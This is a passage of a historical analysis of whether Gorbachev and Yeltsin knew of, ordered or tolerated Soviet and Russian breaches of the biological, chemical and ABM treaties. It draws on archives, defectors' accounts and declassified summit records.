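Most of the evidence about what the leadership knew comes from Vitaly Katayev, a rocket designer who joined the Central Committee's staff in 1974 and kept more than 10,000 pages of its papers. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* also lists his diaries, with notes on the meetings he attended.

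Leitenberg used papers like these to establish that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was discussing the biological program by November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected. Diplomats were then negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, and Soviet officials expected it to bring foreign inspectors into their plants. The Politburo set an 18-month timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, but it intended to keep the rest of the program.

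On that timetable, the weapons should have been gone by about May 1988. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly pushed for extensions, into 1990, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Advanced research never stopped. Production also continued, and officials expected it to last until mid-1991.

The delays resemble the ones Halperin described in Washington, but the Politburo had not decided to obey the treaty. Its plan to clear away the bombs before inspectors could arrive, while keeping the research and the wartime plants, was mostly a way to hide a violation. The military resisted even this, which suggests that it would have resisted an order to close the program much more strongly. Nobody can be sure, because there is no sign that the Politburo gave such an order.

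Gorbachev led the Politburo, so it would be strange if it had planned to destroy a stock of germ weapons without his knowledge. But smaller groups handled much of its business. On 27 July 1989 Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, spoke to a Politburo commission and, by Hoffman's account, presented biological weapons as a poor man's atom bomb. Katayev recorded Kalinin's cost comparison: $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological. Those who heard this could not have gone on believing that Biopreparat only made vaccines, but the meeting is not evidence that anyone told Gorbachev what Kalinin had said.

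### The five-year plan that Alibek read

Alibek's account would prove that Gorbachev knew about the program if it were reliable. In December 1987, he writes, he read the program's secret plan for the five years to 1990 in the KGB archive at Biopreparat's headquarters. He says Gorbachev had signed it. The plan listed smallpox among the diseases to turn into weapons and provided for a virus plant costing 300 million rubles, a new military production site near Kirov, and a 630-litre reactor in which Vector would grow smallpox. According to Alibek, the program received over $1 billion by the end of the decade.

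If so, Gorbachev ordered the violation himself early in his rule. The director of Ovchinnikov's old institute, whom Zilinskas quotes, gives this some support. He lists three joint decrees of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers that governed the work, dated 1973, 1981 and 1985. A 1985 decree would fit a plan running from 1986 to 1990. But the director described the decrees as measures for the country's "biosecurity", and he gave no month for the 1985 decree. Gorbachev took office in March of that year, so his predecessor may have approved it.

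Alibek also dates Gorbachev's rise to power to March 1986, a year late. When asked about Alibek at the talk Wellerstein attended, Leitenberg said that some of Alibek's claims were right and some were not. He gave the example of Alibek's claim that the Soviet military planned to load anthrax onto SS-18 missiles. Leitenberg considers this untrue because engineers worked on the idea but got nowhere. Neither the papers Hoffman published nor Leitenberg's testimony to Congress includes a five-year plan signed by Gorbachev.

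Alibek probably read a plan of this kind, since he was responsible for carrying it out and describes sites where he worked. His account is weaker evidence of what Gorbachev understood. Soviet leaders signed many papers, and the page Gorbachev signed may have listed a budget item without mentioning smallpox.

### A failed attempt at openness

After Pasechnik defected in October 1989, Soviet officials expected questions and argued about how to answer them. Hoffman traces the argument through Katayev's papers. A draft memorandum of 19 December records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, while hinting that the military compound might have been involved.

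On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution to 15 people. It proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that any exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated claims that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague commented that Karpov should not have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" such information.

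The exchange is unusually good evidence because the people in it were writing to one another in secret. The defence minister was giving colleagues in his own government the same false story that diplomats had given the Americans. He was also using the old lies as a reason for new ones, an argument that would get stronger the longer the program lasted. Karpov had tried to disclose a little, and the military made him take it back within a week, which makes it easier to understand his remark to Alibek that he knew the official denial was false.

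### The KGB memo and the decree

Alibek describes two attempts in 1990 to cut back the program. A KGB officer told him that Vladimir Kryuchkov, the chairman of the KGB, had sent Gorbachev a memo recommending that the country scrap its biological production lines. Kryuchkov argued that the secret was out, and that if the Soviet Union opened its sites, the Americans would have to open theirs. Alibek and the officer took the idea to Valery Bykov, the minister who oversaw Biopreparat. Bykov told them, "It will never happen," and sent them away.

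Alibek then drafted a decree for Gorbachev that would end Biopreparat's role as an offensive warfare agency. Kalinin went along because the decree would also free Biopreparat from Bykov's ministry, and he telephoned Gorbachev's office about it every day. The decree came back on 5 May 1990 with an extra paragraph instructing Biopreparat to keep all its facilities ready for further production. Alibek suspected Kalinin's aide Vladimir Davydov of adding it. Kalinin told Alibek, "With this paper, everyone gets to do what he wants to do."

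Alibek used the first paragraph of Gorbachev's decree to order Stepnogorsk to destroy a chamber for testing explosions. Its director asked whether Alibek had been drinking and did nothing until Alibek threatened to dismiss him. The demolition began the following week. Vector converted some of its largest buildings to civilian use, but its director went ahead with a new one for growing dangerous viruses. Davydov authorised railway cars that could carry production plants around the country. Headquarters never sent the decree to the institutes' directors.

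If the decree was genuine, Gorbachev had ordered Biopreparat to give up weapons but stay ready to make them, so staff who carried on could say they were obeying him. He may have intended both, or he may have signed a page he had barely read. If Alibek's suspicion was right, an agency had rewritten his order.

Alibek's dates can't all be right, however. He says Kryuchkov wrote after Moscow had replied to the American and British protest, and that the decree came some time later. According to the documents, the protest came on 14 May, so a decree issued after the reply cannot date from 5 May. Something like what he describes probably happened during 1990, but his account cannot show that Gorbachev knew about the weapons before the protest.

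The Stepnogorsk episode is more useful evidence of whether Gorbachev could have stopped the program. A specific order from Alibek, backed by a credible threat of dismissal, got a reluctant director to comply within weeks. Alibek was only the second-ranking official at Biopreparat, and Gorbachev could have removed its head, Kalinin.

### What Zaikov told him

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered their protest to officials including Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy. They told him their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Lev Zaikov sent Gorbachev his letter the next day.

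Zaikov's three-page letter of 15 May 1990 omitted some facts and included disinformation, such as the claim that the United States was running a similar program. But Zaikov also told Gorbachev that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had twelve "recipes", the program's word for agents ready for production, and the means of using them. The treaty had been in force for ten years by then. The letter alone was enough for Gorbachev to recognise a breach, so from then on the agencies were no longer concealing the violation's existence from him.

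Gorbachev's reason for asking for the letter is less clear. He may have wanted to learn about a program he knew only vaguely. He may equally have known about it for years and needed an agreed version of its history before Secretary of State James Baker arrived in Moscow. The minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo (1990) for 16 May show that it approved instructions for the talks with Baker, based on a note from Zaikov, Kryuchkov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and others. Zaikov signed that note on the same day as his letter to Gorbachev. The men who informed Gorbachev about the weapons were also advising him on what to tell the Americans.

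Baker raised the subject that week in Shevardnadze's limousine, with only two interpreters present. They were on a sightseeing trip to a monastery in Zagorsk, a town where the army had a virus weapons institute. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true, but would check. President Bush raised it privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Margaret Thatcher asked Gorbachev about it six days later, and he replied, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction."

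By then Gorbachev had had Zaikov's letter for more than three weeks. The most charitable interpretation is that he believed the military had dealt with the old stocks and that whatever remained was defensive. Even if he believed this, he did not tell Thatcher about any old stocks.

At the end of July, a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write a reply to Baker, a flat denial that Shevardnadze gave him on 1 August. When Baker spoke of a colossal program in March 1991, Gorbachev asked, "Maybe all this is fantasy?" Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or senior officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze about the program, without success.

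### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations, Gorbachev's government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, but the Defence Ministry refused to open any military site. Kalinin asked Alibek to choose which institutes to "sacrifice", and Alibek included Pasechnik's, where staff had already removed the evidence.

Alibek hosted the first two visits. The bus driver had instructions not to hurry. At Lyubychany, south of Moscow, the director talked about his research for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, which left a few hours for the inspection. The institutes had stocked up on vodka and cognac. When the leader of the British group took out a tape recorder, Alibek objected and negotiated for some time before giving in. Kalinin was delighted with Alibek's reports.

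The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. The visits show that a leader's agreement to open up achieves little when the agency chooses the sites and sets the timetable. Gorbachev could have sent his own representative with the delegation, but nothing in Alibek's account suggests that he did.

### Ignorance

Discussing Gorbachev's denials of 1990 and 1991, Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that he knew of an illegal program. Hoffman agrees that Gorbachev knew many of the details by then, but calls his role before May 1990 unclear. Their disagreement is therefore about his first five years in power. The evidence for those years is a 1986 Politburo discussion, which makes it likely that he knew at least that the weapons existed, and Alibek's five-year plan, which adds only a little.

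One of Gorbachev's closest aides, however, told Hoffman that the military had promised Gorbachev it would shut the program down and never did, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a 2009 talk by Hoffman. A loyal aide has reason to blame the military. If the account is true, Gorbachev must still have known about the program to obtain the promise, and after the ambassadors' protest he had good reason to doubt that the military had kept it.

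Leitenberg's claim that officers habitually lied to Gorbachev is compatible with all this. The lies probably affected what he believed about the program's size, how far the destruction had gone, and whether the Americans had a program too. Alibek himself doubted that they did, and in 1990 he asked two intelligence generals for evidence. After a few weeks they gave him a list of sites that he already knew to be inactive. If Gorbachev had asked them the same question, he might have received a more confident answer.

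### Weakness

In Gorbachev's last two years in office, the Warsaw Pact collapsed, Germany reunified, the Baltic republics demanded independence, food ran short in the cities and Yeltsin became a rival for power. Gorbachev turned for support to the hardliners in the army and the KGB, the people least likely to help him expose a secret weapons program. Leitenberg thinks Gorbachev would have liked to mothball the program but was too busy with these crises.

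This explains 1990 and 1991 much better than it explains 1986 to 1988, when he was strong enough to overrule the military on larger matters. Soon after taking office, he turned down what Hoffman calls a "colossal new plan" for a Soviet answer to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Refusing a new program is easier than closing an old one, but his arms treaties also scrapped weapons that the armed forces already had.

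Those treaties gave Gorbachev something to offer his generals, because the Americans were giving up weapons too. He had no such concession to offer them for ending the biological program, since the United States had already destroyed its biological stocks by 1972. The Soviet Union had also claimed for years to be complying with the biological treaty. Closing the program openly would have meant admitting that his country had cheated since 1975, which would have damaged his own reputation for honesty. Closing it quietly would have avoided this, but he would have had to rely on Kalinin and the 15th Directorate to tell him it was done.

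A dispute over a laser site gives some idea of how long openness could take. American officials had pointed to Soviet anti-missile research, and in February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting American scientists to the test site at Sary Shagan to show them how little there was to fear. Hardliners objected that the lasers were outdated and that the Americans would not believe it. The Central Committee rejected the proposal within a week. Velikhov took a group there in July 1989, and one visitor called what they saw a relic. Revealing this weakness had taken more than two years, even though it was in the Soviet Union's interest. The biological program, by contrast, was a real violation, and far more people stood to lose from its disclosure.

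### Consent

Gorbachev may have wanted to keep the program. Hoffman's possible explanations include a military that wanted a strategic reserve and a leader who wanted to hold something back to counter the American missile shield. The program's funding is consistent with this. In 1990, while hospitals lacked syringes, an official at the state planning agency told Alibek that he had 300 million rubles for him and complained that Alibek had not proposed enough programs to spend it on. When Alibek suggested medical projects, the official dismissed the idea. A leader who wanted to shrink the program would presumably have cut its budget first, though a weak leader might not have known about the money.

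Western governments made it easy for Gorbachev to let the program continue. They pressed him about it only in private, and he could deny everything and still get his arms treaties. According to Wellerstein, Leitenberg called Bush's reluctance to confront Gorbachev "terrible".

The most likely explanation is that Gorbachev let the program continue partly by choice and partly because he was too weak to stop it, and that the balance between the two changed over time. In the late 1980s he could probably have stopped production and dismissed the program's managers, but he seems to have settled for a plan to remove the most incriminating evidence. By the time Western pressure forced him to reconsider the program, he needed the support of the people who protected it. Ignorance explains some of his inaction, but much less than his defenders' case requires.

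| Period | What the leader knew | What the leader ordered | Kind of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 to 1982, under Brezhnev | The essentials, as the military presented them | Expansion | Ordered |
| March 1985 to October 1986 | Uncertain | A five-year plan, if Alibek is right | Ordered if he is right; otherwise unclear |
| From November 1986: stockpiles | Probably the essentials | Destruction in 18 months, then later deadlines | Tolerated |
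| From November 1986: research and plants | Probably the outline | That they continue | Ordered, if Gorbachev approved the Politburo's plan |
| From May 1990 | Enough to recognise a breach | Denials, and perhaps a contradictory decree | Tolerated, with important parts concealed |

The military came close to defying an order when it missed a Politburo deadline for destroying the stockpiles. The stockpiles still count as tolerated, because the leadership kept accepting new deadlines and punished nobody. A record of Gorbachev demanding the destruction and the generals refusing would change that classification.

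Whether Gorbachev could have stopped the program in 1990 and 1991 depends partly on whether a firm order would have required him to dismiss a few officials or led to his own removal. In August 1991 Yazov and Kryuchkov joined a coup against him. They acted to stop a treaty that would have weakened Moscow's control over the republics, and if Alibek's information was right, Kryuchkov had favoured scrapping the production lines. But Gorbachev would have needed both men to enforce an order against the 15th Directorate, and by that summer neither was loyal to him.

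## Why did Yeltsin's 1992 decree fail to open Russia's military laboratories?

Boris Yeltsin inherited the biological weapons program when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev had never admitted that it existed, and the one order attributed to him contradicted itself. Within four months, Yeltsin had admitted the program's existence and banned it in writing. Yet more than twenty years later, the army's three main biological laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors. If a leader's order was defied at any point in this history, it was probably in the spring and summer of 1992.

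### The admission and the decree

Yeltsin learned about the program early. Late in 1991 the United States gave his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum describing it, and Yeltsin received a good report on it from one of his deputies. According to Hansard (1992), the record of debates in Parliament, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, discussed security with Yeltsin in Moscow on 20 January 1992 and again, with Prime Minister John Major, on 30 January. Yeltsin privately told British and American officials that the Soviet leadership had lied to them.

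In public, Yeltsin was more guarded with the British. In *Mr Major's Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation* (John Major Archive, 1992), both governments reaffirmed their "strong commitment" to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia later admitted that experimental production lines were still running that day. Two days later, at a news conference with Yeltsin, President Bush said the new relationship was "based on trust" (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia*, 1992).

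Historians can't yet check exactly what Yeltsin told the British in private. The National Archives' catalogue entry *DEFENCE. Biological and chemical weapons policy and export controls* shows that a government department still holds the prime minister's file for June 1991 to December 1993.

In January 1992, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, head of the 15th Directorate, and Yuri Kalinin, still head of Biopreparat, advised Yeltsin to continue the program. Officers may argue against a policy before the leader decides, so this advice was not defiance. Yeltsin rejected it, setting up a commission on 28 February to deal with the weapons and decreeing an end to the program on 11 April.

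According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin apparently presumed that a decree would be enough. Yeltsin gave the job of enforcing it to the people whose work he was supposed to be closing down. Anatoly Kuntsevich, a retired general who had run the army's poison gas program, headed the commission responsible, according to Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*. In 1982 Kuntsevich had officially stated that the Soviet Union would not answer a new type of American chemical weapon with its own, but he then developed one. Oleg Ignatiev, who had handled biological weapons for the Military-Industrial Commission since the early 1980s, also joined the commission. Yevstigneyev, who had wanted the work to continue, "personally supervised" the destruction of laboratories and production lines in 1992, according to *Everything That They Say About Us Is a Myth*, a 1998 Izvestiya interview with him.

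Using insiders made some sense, because compartmentation meant that hardly anyone else knew where everything was. But there is no sign that Yeltsin sent an outsider to check what they told him.

Yeltsin promised Western leaders that he would "soon" dismiss Yevstigneyev, Kalinin, Kuntsevich and another general, Stanislav Petrov. He did not remove Kuntsevich until April 1994, and Yevstigneyev was still a deputy chief of the army's biological defence branch in 1998.

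### A letter about plague

A few months after the decree, Russian diplomats gave the United Nations a declaration about the old program. It named several research sites, including Pasechnik's former institute in St Petersburg, and stated that all offensive work had stopped on the day of the decree.

By then another scientist from that institute had defected. On 24 August 1992 Hurd and the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to Kozyrev that parts of the program "are in fact being continued covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". The letter, which Urban (1993) obtained for *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, described work that would allow industrial production of a plague strain resistant to heat, cold and 16 antibiotics. Pasechnik told Urban that nobody had made such a strain by the time he left in 1989, so if the intelligence was right, the scientists had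 made progress since then.

The letter is the best evidence that officials defied Yeltsin, but Hurd and Eagleburger may only have been guessing about what he knew, even if they had good intelligence about the plague. They wanted Yeltsin's help, and telling his foreign minister that the president had been deceived was the politest way to make the accusation. A few days after Urban's article appeared, a member of Parliament asked the government to publish the letter and any reply. The minister, Douglas Hogg, refused because the exchanges were confidential (Hansard (1993)).

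Russia's foreign ministry seems not to have known whether the work was continuing. Its deputy minister, Grigory Berdennikov, had asked Biopreparat, and he told Urban, "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

In September 1992 American and British officials secured a Trilateral Statement in Moscow, in which Russia admitted the Soviet violation, said that experimental production had continued until March 1992, and promised access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites. Alibek, who knew far more about the program than Pasechnik did, left for the United States that autumn.

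### How reciprocity kept the inspectors out

Visits to other sites followed between 1992 and 1994 and confirmed what the Americans and British already believed, but they were less persuasive inside Russia. In November 1992 Russian news agencies reported that the St Petersburg institute had made only vaccines and that there were "no grounds" for the charges against it, according to headlines collected by JPRS (1992), an American government translation service. When Urban visited the next month, the director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Sventitsky stuck to this even after hearing that officials in Moscow had confirmed the institute's role, but one of his scientists whispered to Urban not to believe him.

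No visitor got into the military laboratories. The Defence Ministry did not need to refuse the visits, because the Trilateral Statement had made them reciprocal, which gave Russian negotiators two ways to postpone them.

In exchange for access to its military laboratories, Russia demanded access to American military medical laboratories, including the Navy's research units in other countries. The United States had closed its biological weapons program more than twenty years earlier, so it had nothing equivalent to show. It would presumably also have needed the host countries' agreement to open the overseas units.

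They also insisted on settling procedures, including "rules of the road", "modalities" and lists of definitions, before any military visit. They argued that the lack of such rules had led the Americans and British to make false accusations after earlier visits. The demand was hard to reject outright because inspectors do need rules about samples, photographs and questions. But every undefined term was a reason to hold another meeting, and no visit could take place until every term was settled.

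When Russia's diplomats did agree to something, the Defence Ministry and officials from the old Military-Industrial Commission reversed it. The Americans and British were therefore negotiating with people who could not deliver what they promised, and the talks were over by 1996.

British officials had opposed reciprocity when Gorbachev was still in power, and events proved them right. But some Russian officers may have demanded it sincerely, because they believed the old story of a hidden American program and wanted to look for it. Officers who simply wanted to keep foreigners out would have taken the same position in the talks, so the demand alone is weak evidence of a continuing weapons program.

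In September 1998, Clinton and Yeltsin called for a successful end to separate talks among the treaty's parties on a protocol to strengthen the treaty (Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition* (1998)). The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001.

### What Yeltsin told Clinton

Three declassified American records show Yeltsin's position hardening, or at least his defence minister's position replacing it.

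At Vancouver on 4 April 1993, Yeltsin raised the subject. He told Clinton "We shut all the doors" and said the staff had gone to other institutions. He said the Americans could inspect "any time and in any town" without waiting for an invitation (The White House's *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993)). He had brought his finance, foreign and atomic energy ministers but not his defence minister, Pavel Grachev.

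Clinton and Yeltsin met again in the Kremlin on 14 January 1994, with General Grachev present. Clinton said that American specialists believed illegal work was still going on. Yeltsin shook his head vigorously and pointed at Grachev, who shook his head too. "There is no illegal work," Yeltsin said. Grachev said there had been three visits so far and offered to open "any other facility", but only "on a reciprocal basis" (The White House's *Second Expanded Bilateral Session with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1994)). Yeltsin endorsed this, and Clinton welcomed it. Yeltsin's own invitation nine months earlier had been unconditional, but neither president remarked on the difference.

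Yeltsin was also badly informed that day. He told Clinton that Russia had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a little later Grachev listed three problems Russia would have to solve before it could ratify.

In Washington on 27 September 1994, Yeltsin asked whether the Americans had received a Russian report on biological weapons. The American ambassador had received it the day before, and Vice President Al Gore said it was still being translated. Yeltsin said, "We have told you everything about our BW program in that report," and twice added that Russia had kept its promise (White House, *Expanded Session on Security Issues with President Yeltsin of the Russian Federation*, 1994). He wanted a similar exchange of information on nuclear warheads, and the conversation moved on to that. Clinton kept raising the biological program, and by 1996 Yeltsin had told him to stop raising it.

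Yeltsin may have believed what he said in Vancouver, since he would hardly have offered inspections anywhere at any time if he had known it was false. It is much harder to believe that he still had no doubts in 1994, after two years of Western complaints.

### Novichok and the chemists who talked

Some of the same generals faced similar accusations about chemical weapons, this time from Russians who had worked on them. Vil Mirzayanov was a scientist at a secret chemical weapons laboratory in Moscow. In September 1992, the month of the Trilateral Statement, he and the environmental activist Lev Fedorov revealed in Moscow News that the laboratory was still developing Novichok, a group of nerve agents that became widely known in 2018, when one poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Some of the agents were for binary weapons, which produce the agent by combining two less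 dangerous chemicals.

The Security Ministry, a successor to the KGB, arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets. Reformers in parliament got him out of prison after 11 days, but the case continued. In March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosures a crime. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. Vladimir Uglev, who helped design the agents, supported Mirzayanov in print and lost his job.

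Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the treaty was not yet in force, so developing a new nerve agent did not violate it. However, Moscow had agreed with Washington in 1989 to exchange data on chemical weapons, and in June 1992 Bush and Yeltsin agreed to carry out new provisions for detailed exchanges and inspections (Public Papers of the Presidents (1992)). Kuntsevich's office was responsible for the lists of agents under development, but Waller writes that it had supplied nothing by December 1993.

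Kuntsevich had meanwhile asked for $600 million in foreign money to destroy Russia's old chemical stocks, and then for $1 billion. Mirzayanov claimed that the generals meant to spend some of it on binary weapons, but he offered no financial records to prove this. As of April 2001 Russia had destroyed none of the stocks, partly because parliament had provided no money.

The managers had personal reasons to continue. They told staff to ignore safety rules so that tests of one agent would finish in time to compete for the 1987 Lenin Prize. A leak poisoned the chemist Andrei Zheleznyakov, and the KGB told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage. He died in 1993. Kuntsevich and his colleagues received their prize from Gorbachev in 1991.

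Waller, who was campaigning for the scientists, describes the military and the former KGB as "states within the state" and says elected leaders apparently did not know about the program. His own evidence partly contradicts this, because Prime Minister Chernomyrdin signed a decree changing the law to help convict Mirzayanov for disclosing it. Chernomyrdin may not have known about Novichok before September 1992, but after signing that decree he can't have thought that Mirzayanov had made it all up.

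### Defiance, indifference or consent

Defiance explains the decree's failure fairly well. Yeltsin had given a specific order, Western intelligence found that work continued, and he complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. American compliance reports up to 1995 in effect described him as wanting to end the program but unable to do so. The generals also had little to fear from contradicting him. Yeltsin had admitted that an accident at a military laboratory caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, as the Jamestown Foundation noted in its news bulletin. In 1998 Yevstigneyev, still a serving officer, told Izvestiya that the accident was a myth. He said he had entered three explanations into a computer and sabotage had scored highest.

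But a leader who wants to be obeyed usually does something about disobedience, and Leitenberg calls Yeltsin "unconcerned and essentially oblivious". Yeltsin could overrule his defence minister, Grachev, at least on subjects that interested him, so James Goodby, an American ambassador who dealt with him, was too sweeping when he compared him to the Wizard of Oz and said that he did not run his own government. In the September 1994 meeting, Grachev argued for keeping some short-range nuclear weapons, and Yeltsin told him in front of the Americans, "I cannot agree." When Grachev wanted to refer another proposal to experts, Yeltsin replied that they would get it "all balled up". He never overruled Grachev on the biological laboratories in these three meetings.

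Yeltsin may also have consented to keeping the laboratories closed. In October 1993 he ordered the army to crush an armed revolt by his parliament, and tanks shelled the building. He owed Grachev a great deal after that. The trilateral talks began to stall at the end of that year, and Grachev set his condition at the Kremlin meeting three months after the shelling. No document connects these events, and Yeltsin had been neglecting the problem since before the revolt. Still, fighting the Defence Ministry over three laboratories to please Clinton would have hurt Yeltsin politically.

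Most plausibly, officials defied the decree in 1992 and Yeltsin tolerated their resistance from about 1993. By then he knew of the Western evidence and had the power to dismiss the people responsible; the army did not rebel when he removed Kuntsevich in 1994. The Defence Ministry plainly blocked the access that Russia had promised, but nobody outside Russia knows how much weapons work continued in the laboratories after 1992. If that work stopped, the decree achieved its main purpose, and Russia broke only its promise to prove it.

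### The institutes that opened and the three that did not

Unlike the military laboratories, Biopreparat's institutes and the agriculture ministry's laboratories opened to foreigners, because American and European programs paid them to convert to civilian work. According to Leitenberg, this access gave assurance that they were doing legitimate research and business. Pasechnik recalled that his former colleagues had once said they had well-paid jobs and saw no reason to do anything else. That changed when the state ran out of money, and by 1992 some Biopreparat scientists were boasting that they could make a cancer drug far more cheaply than Western firms.

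Converting a laboratory to civilian work did not guarantee that it would stay converted. One Russian scientist told American diplomats that biological laboratories would be the easiest part of the arms industry to convert, and the diplomat who reported this added that they might be just as easy to convert back.

The army's three institutes never made this bargain. They study viruses at Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), bacteria at Kirov and "technical problems" at Yekaterinburg. Yevstigneyev told Izvestiya in 1998 that they did only defensive work and that poor funding had driven them to sell their services. They made the country's only anthrax vaccine and helped clean up oil spills, which gave them some civilian income that did not depend on admitting foreign inspectors. He claimed that journalists were "almost permanent residents", but a reporter on a guided visit can't take samples or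 read production records.

In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the three military laboratories were still closed and that outsiders could not know whether they continued an offensive program. The US State Department later became more certain, and stated in its 2021 compliance report that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program, in violation of the treaty. In October 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of extensive new construction at Sergiyev Posad, including buildings with features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous viruses. Those buildings would also suit defensive research, and satellite images cannot show what scientists do inside them.

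Leaders' lack of control probably no longer explains why the laboratories are closed. Yeltsin's officials resisted a ban he had announced to the world, but Vladimir Putin wrote in February 2012 that Russia needed weapons based on "new physical principles", and he included "genetic" ones in his list. Leitenberg points out that such weapons would break the treaty and that Putin never withdrew or clarified the remark. One word in a list, which the Defence Ministry may have drafted, does not prove that he ordered a program. But Putin has had far longer than Yeltsin to open the laboratories, and he has much firmer control of the army. If the laboratories are making weapons now, he has very probably approved the work or chosen to let it continue.

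## Can leaders be believed when they say the military or scientists misled them?

Gorbachev's denials about biological weapons are hard to judge, partly because a deceived leader and a guilty one would say much the same thing. The evidence is better in three other disputes, where outsiders can check the claim that subordinates misbehaved against internal papers or laboratory samples.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

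The ABM Treaty required each country to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside a country can also track warheads heading for nearby targets and guide interceptors to them. Such a radar takes years to build and could be the first step toward the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. In White House messages from 1988, published in the *Editorial Note* of the US State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials called the warning they gained from the rule "lead time protection".

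According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Brezhnev's government approved a new series of radars in September 1979. One would be built at Yeniseysk, near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, and face north-east across Soviet territory. It would close a gap through which American submarines in the Pacific could fire missiles undetected. Podvig thinks the gap mattered little, because those missiles were a very unlikely choice for a disarming first strike.

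The radar could lawfully have been built at Norilsk, in the Arctic, but the weather there was brutal and the area lacked the infrastructure for such a project. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes two former Soviet arms control experts who say that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the debate toward the cheaper inland site. The violation therefore began with an order. Officials could tell foreigners that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

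On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it "took some time" for the leadership to learn "the whole truth and the history about the station". He called the radar an open violation and said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. In the same *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1989), he said that he and Gorbachev had learned of the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan from the radio and newspapers. That is believable, since neither man was yet among the top leaders. They may not have known about the choice of radar site either, but they had been running Soviet foreign policy since 1985.

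On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev wrote a reference note, since translated by the National Security Archive, for his superiors in the Central Committee's defence department. He said the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI of the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He added that Soviet officials had told the Americans many times that the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this.

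Shevardnadze may never have read Katayev's note, so it doesn't prove that he knew. He did sign a later paper, held by the National Security Archive, titled *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* and dated 21 November 1987. Zaikov, Yazov and the KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, were among the other signatories. They put "violations" in inverted commas and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. They suggested extending a halt in construction if the Americans did the same in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if the Soviet Union and the United States each gave up for ten years the right to leave the treaty.

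Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, calls Shevardnadze's 1989 claim dubious because he had signed this paper. His signature proves that he was dealing with the problem and knew what the Americans alleged. It doesn't quite prove he knew they were right, since the signatories conceded nothing, but he could have found out from just a map and the text of the treaty.

By August 1988 one of his senior diplomats, Viktor Karpov, had privately conceded to General William Burns, head of the American arms control agency, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. Karpov, who later signed the false denial about biological weapons, offered to restrict the radar's beam and then suggested that the two countries run it together. In New York the next month, he proposed removing only the transmitter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), he said the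 site had cost "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" and that many people at home opposed any dismantling. He readily acknowledged that the decision dated from Brezhnev's time.

Karpov was bargaining, which makes his account of Moscow politics less credible. He told Burns about a Kremlin faction strongly opposed to destroying the radar only after Burns had rejected his wording for a joint statement. His complaint about the money is easier to believe, because almost every Soviet offer would have saved some of the building.

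Shevardnadze's excuse may be true for his first year or so in office. From the end of 1986, the leadership either knew that the radar broke the treaty or could have learned it from its own staff, which makes this a tolerated violation. Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in construction in October 1987, but his government spent almost two more years trying to get something in return for the site.

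### The army divisions that joined the navy

In 1990 Soviet generals really did act behind a minister's back, but the minister was Shevardnadze rather than Gorbachev.

On 19 November that year, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The day before, they had exchanged data on their forces. Since July 1988 the Soviet totals had fallen from 41,580 to 20,694 for tanks, from 57,800 to 29,348 for armoured vehicles, and from 42,400 to 13,828 for artillery.

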